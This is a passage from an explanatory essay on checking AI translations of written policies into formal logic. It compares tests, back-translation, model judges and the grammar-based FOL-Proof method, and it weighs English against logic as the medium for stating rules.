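Tests are another way to compare a program with its text. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends two kinds. In the first, software generates scenarios that the customer uses to judge whether the rules are correct. In the second, the customer writes sample questions and answers to check whether the models translate them properly. Quinn and von Hippel also describe tests that run a program and its formal model on the same inputs, a method von Hippel used in earlier work on GossipSub, a network messaging protocol.

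A test finds an error only if the right and wrong rules give different answers on it. In the library example, a question about Mia reveals the error in draft 3, but a question about Raj doesn't. If there are two candidate rules, a solver can search for a case where they differ. PICK did this and helped people choose the right expression more often. If there is only one candidate, someone has to think of a case that would reveal an error.

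A language model can judge far more examples than a person can. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates an airline's written policy into Datalog, runs the result on recorded conversations and compares its decisions with those of a model given the policy in English. The paper describes this as measuring how consistent the Datalog rules are with the model's interpretation. If the model that wrote the rules misinterpreted a clause, a similar model acting as judge may well make the same error.

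Once a check has found an error, the model must still correct it. In the study of medical devices, concrete counterexamples from a solver were the most useful feedback. Clark and Katz gave language models up to three attempts to repair each of 500 faulty translations. The models fixed 4.8% when simply asked to try again, 22.8% when given a short diagnosis of the error, and 62.6% when shown acceptable formulas. The last result is weaker evidence of their ability to repair errors, because they had little to do beyond copying the formulas.

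### Translating back into English

For people who can't read logic, the most natural check is to have a model translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. But the second translation may hide a mistake in the first. A model that sees draft 3 might write "Members may borrow unless they owe a fine", because that is the usual library rule. The airline project tries to reduce this risk by not showing the original text to the model that translates back, but the model can still produce the expected sentence from general knowledge.

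Clark and Katz tested several such checks on formulas that were either correct or contained one deliberate change, such as a missing negation. A good check accepts the correct formulas and rejects the changed ones.

| Check | Simple sentences: correct accepted | Simple sentences: wrong rejected | Long sentences: correct accepted | Long sentences: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into English and back into logic, then test equivalence | 90% | 22% | 1% | 99% |
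| Translate into English and compare clause by clause | 53% | 86% | 59% | 68% |
| Ask a model whether the formula is right | 80% | 98% | 99% | 50% |
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Translating back and testing for equivalence missed most errors on simple sentences and rejected nearly everything on long ones. Comparing clause by clause worked much better on another set of simple sentences, with about 98% on both counts, so the result depends heavily on the text. These checks used the same small models as the translation experiment. Stronger models would probably do better, but someone would have to repeat the test with them to find out how much.

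FOL-Proof, the method Clark and Katz propose, checks a language model's formula without using a language model to reach its verdict. It analyses the English sentence with a large hand-written grammar and produces every reading the grammar allows. Fixed rules turn each reading into a formula, and a solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of these. If the software can't analyse the sentence or complete the search, it gives no verdict.

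FOL-Proof often gave no verdict. In one collection of simple sentences, it accepted 78% of the correct reference formulas and abstained on the rest. Clark and Katz also used it as a filter, letting a solver answer a question only if FOL-Proof had approved every sentence. On three benchmarks, all the solver's answers were then right, but it answered only 26%, 57% and 70% of the questions. These benchmarks use simple, artificial English, and the researchers had to prepare separate translation rules for each. A section of the Housing Act, with its references to other sections, would be far harder to analyse.

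The grammar also permits readings that people would not. FOL-Proof accepted a formula for "Some A is not P" that means "no A is P". With that formula, "some member does not owe a fine" would imply that no member owes one, and a draft based on it would pass the check and mislead the library.

### English or logic

Given all this checking, translation may not be worthwhile. The 2023 survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues favours natural language as the medium for reasoning, partly because it suits conclusions that are likely but not certain. The case has grown stronger since then, because current models can follow a written policy through many steps without a solver, which avoids translation errors. For a one-off question to the library, a direct answer from a good model will usually be quicker and good enough.

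Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, argue that the better medium depends on how exact the result has to be. English is efficient because speakers can leave things out. Someone who asks for a poem will accept any of a vast number of poems, and would waste time describing one precisely. The paper calls the amount of information needed to get an acceptable result the task's specificity, $\sigma$, measured in bits. Describing the task in English then takes at least

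$$L_{\text{English}} \geq \sigma + \Delta$$

bits, where $\Delta$ is the extra cost of using a language designed for every subject to describe one narrow domain. A formal description always specifies the result completely. If this takes $H$ bits at a minimum and the formal language adds $R$ bits of redundancy, its length is $H + R$. English must therefore be the longer of the two whenever

$$\sigma > H + R - \Delta.$$

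Suppose that $H$ is 1,000 bits, $R$ is 200 and $\Delta$ is 400. The formal description takes 1,200 bits whatever the task. An English description may take only 500 bits if any of a wide range of results will do and $\sigma$ is 100, but it takes at least 1,400 if every detail matters and $\sigma$ is 1,000. The crossover exists only if $R$ is smaller than $\Delta$, so if the formal language is too clumsy, the formal description is never shorter than the English one.

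The theorem formalizes a familiar experience in legal drafting, where English that leaves nothing open becomes very long. But the theorem compares only lengths, and a shorter text isn't necessarily easier to write or check. A lawyer may prefer three pages of English to one page of Prolog. The theorem also assumes that formal descriptions specify everything, which isn't true of all logic programs. A program for staff rotas can state the requirements and let the solver choose among many acceptable rotas.

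Wagner and colleagues recommend systems that let people move between natural language and logic, and many policies need both. A library, for example, needs exact rules about who may borrow, because two members in the same position should get the same answer. A logic program can guarantee this once someone has entered the facts. But the library may prefer to leave "the librarian may waive a fine in cases of hardship" in English. A language model could translate that sentence into logic only by inventing a definition of hardship that the library never adopted.
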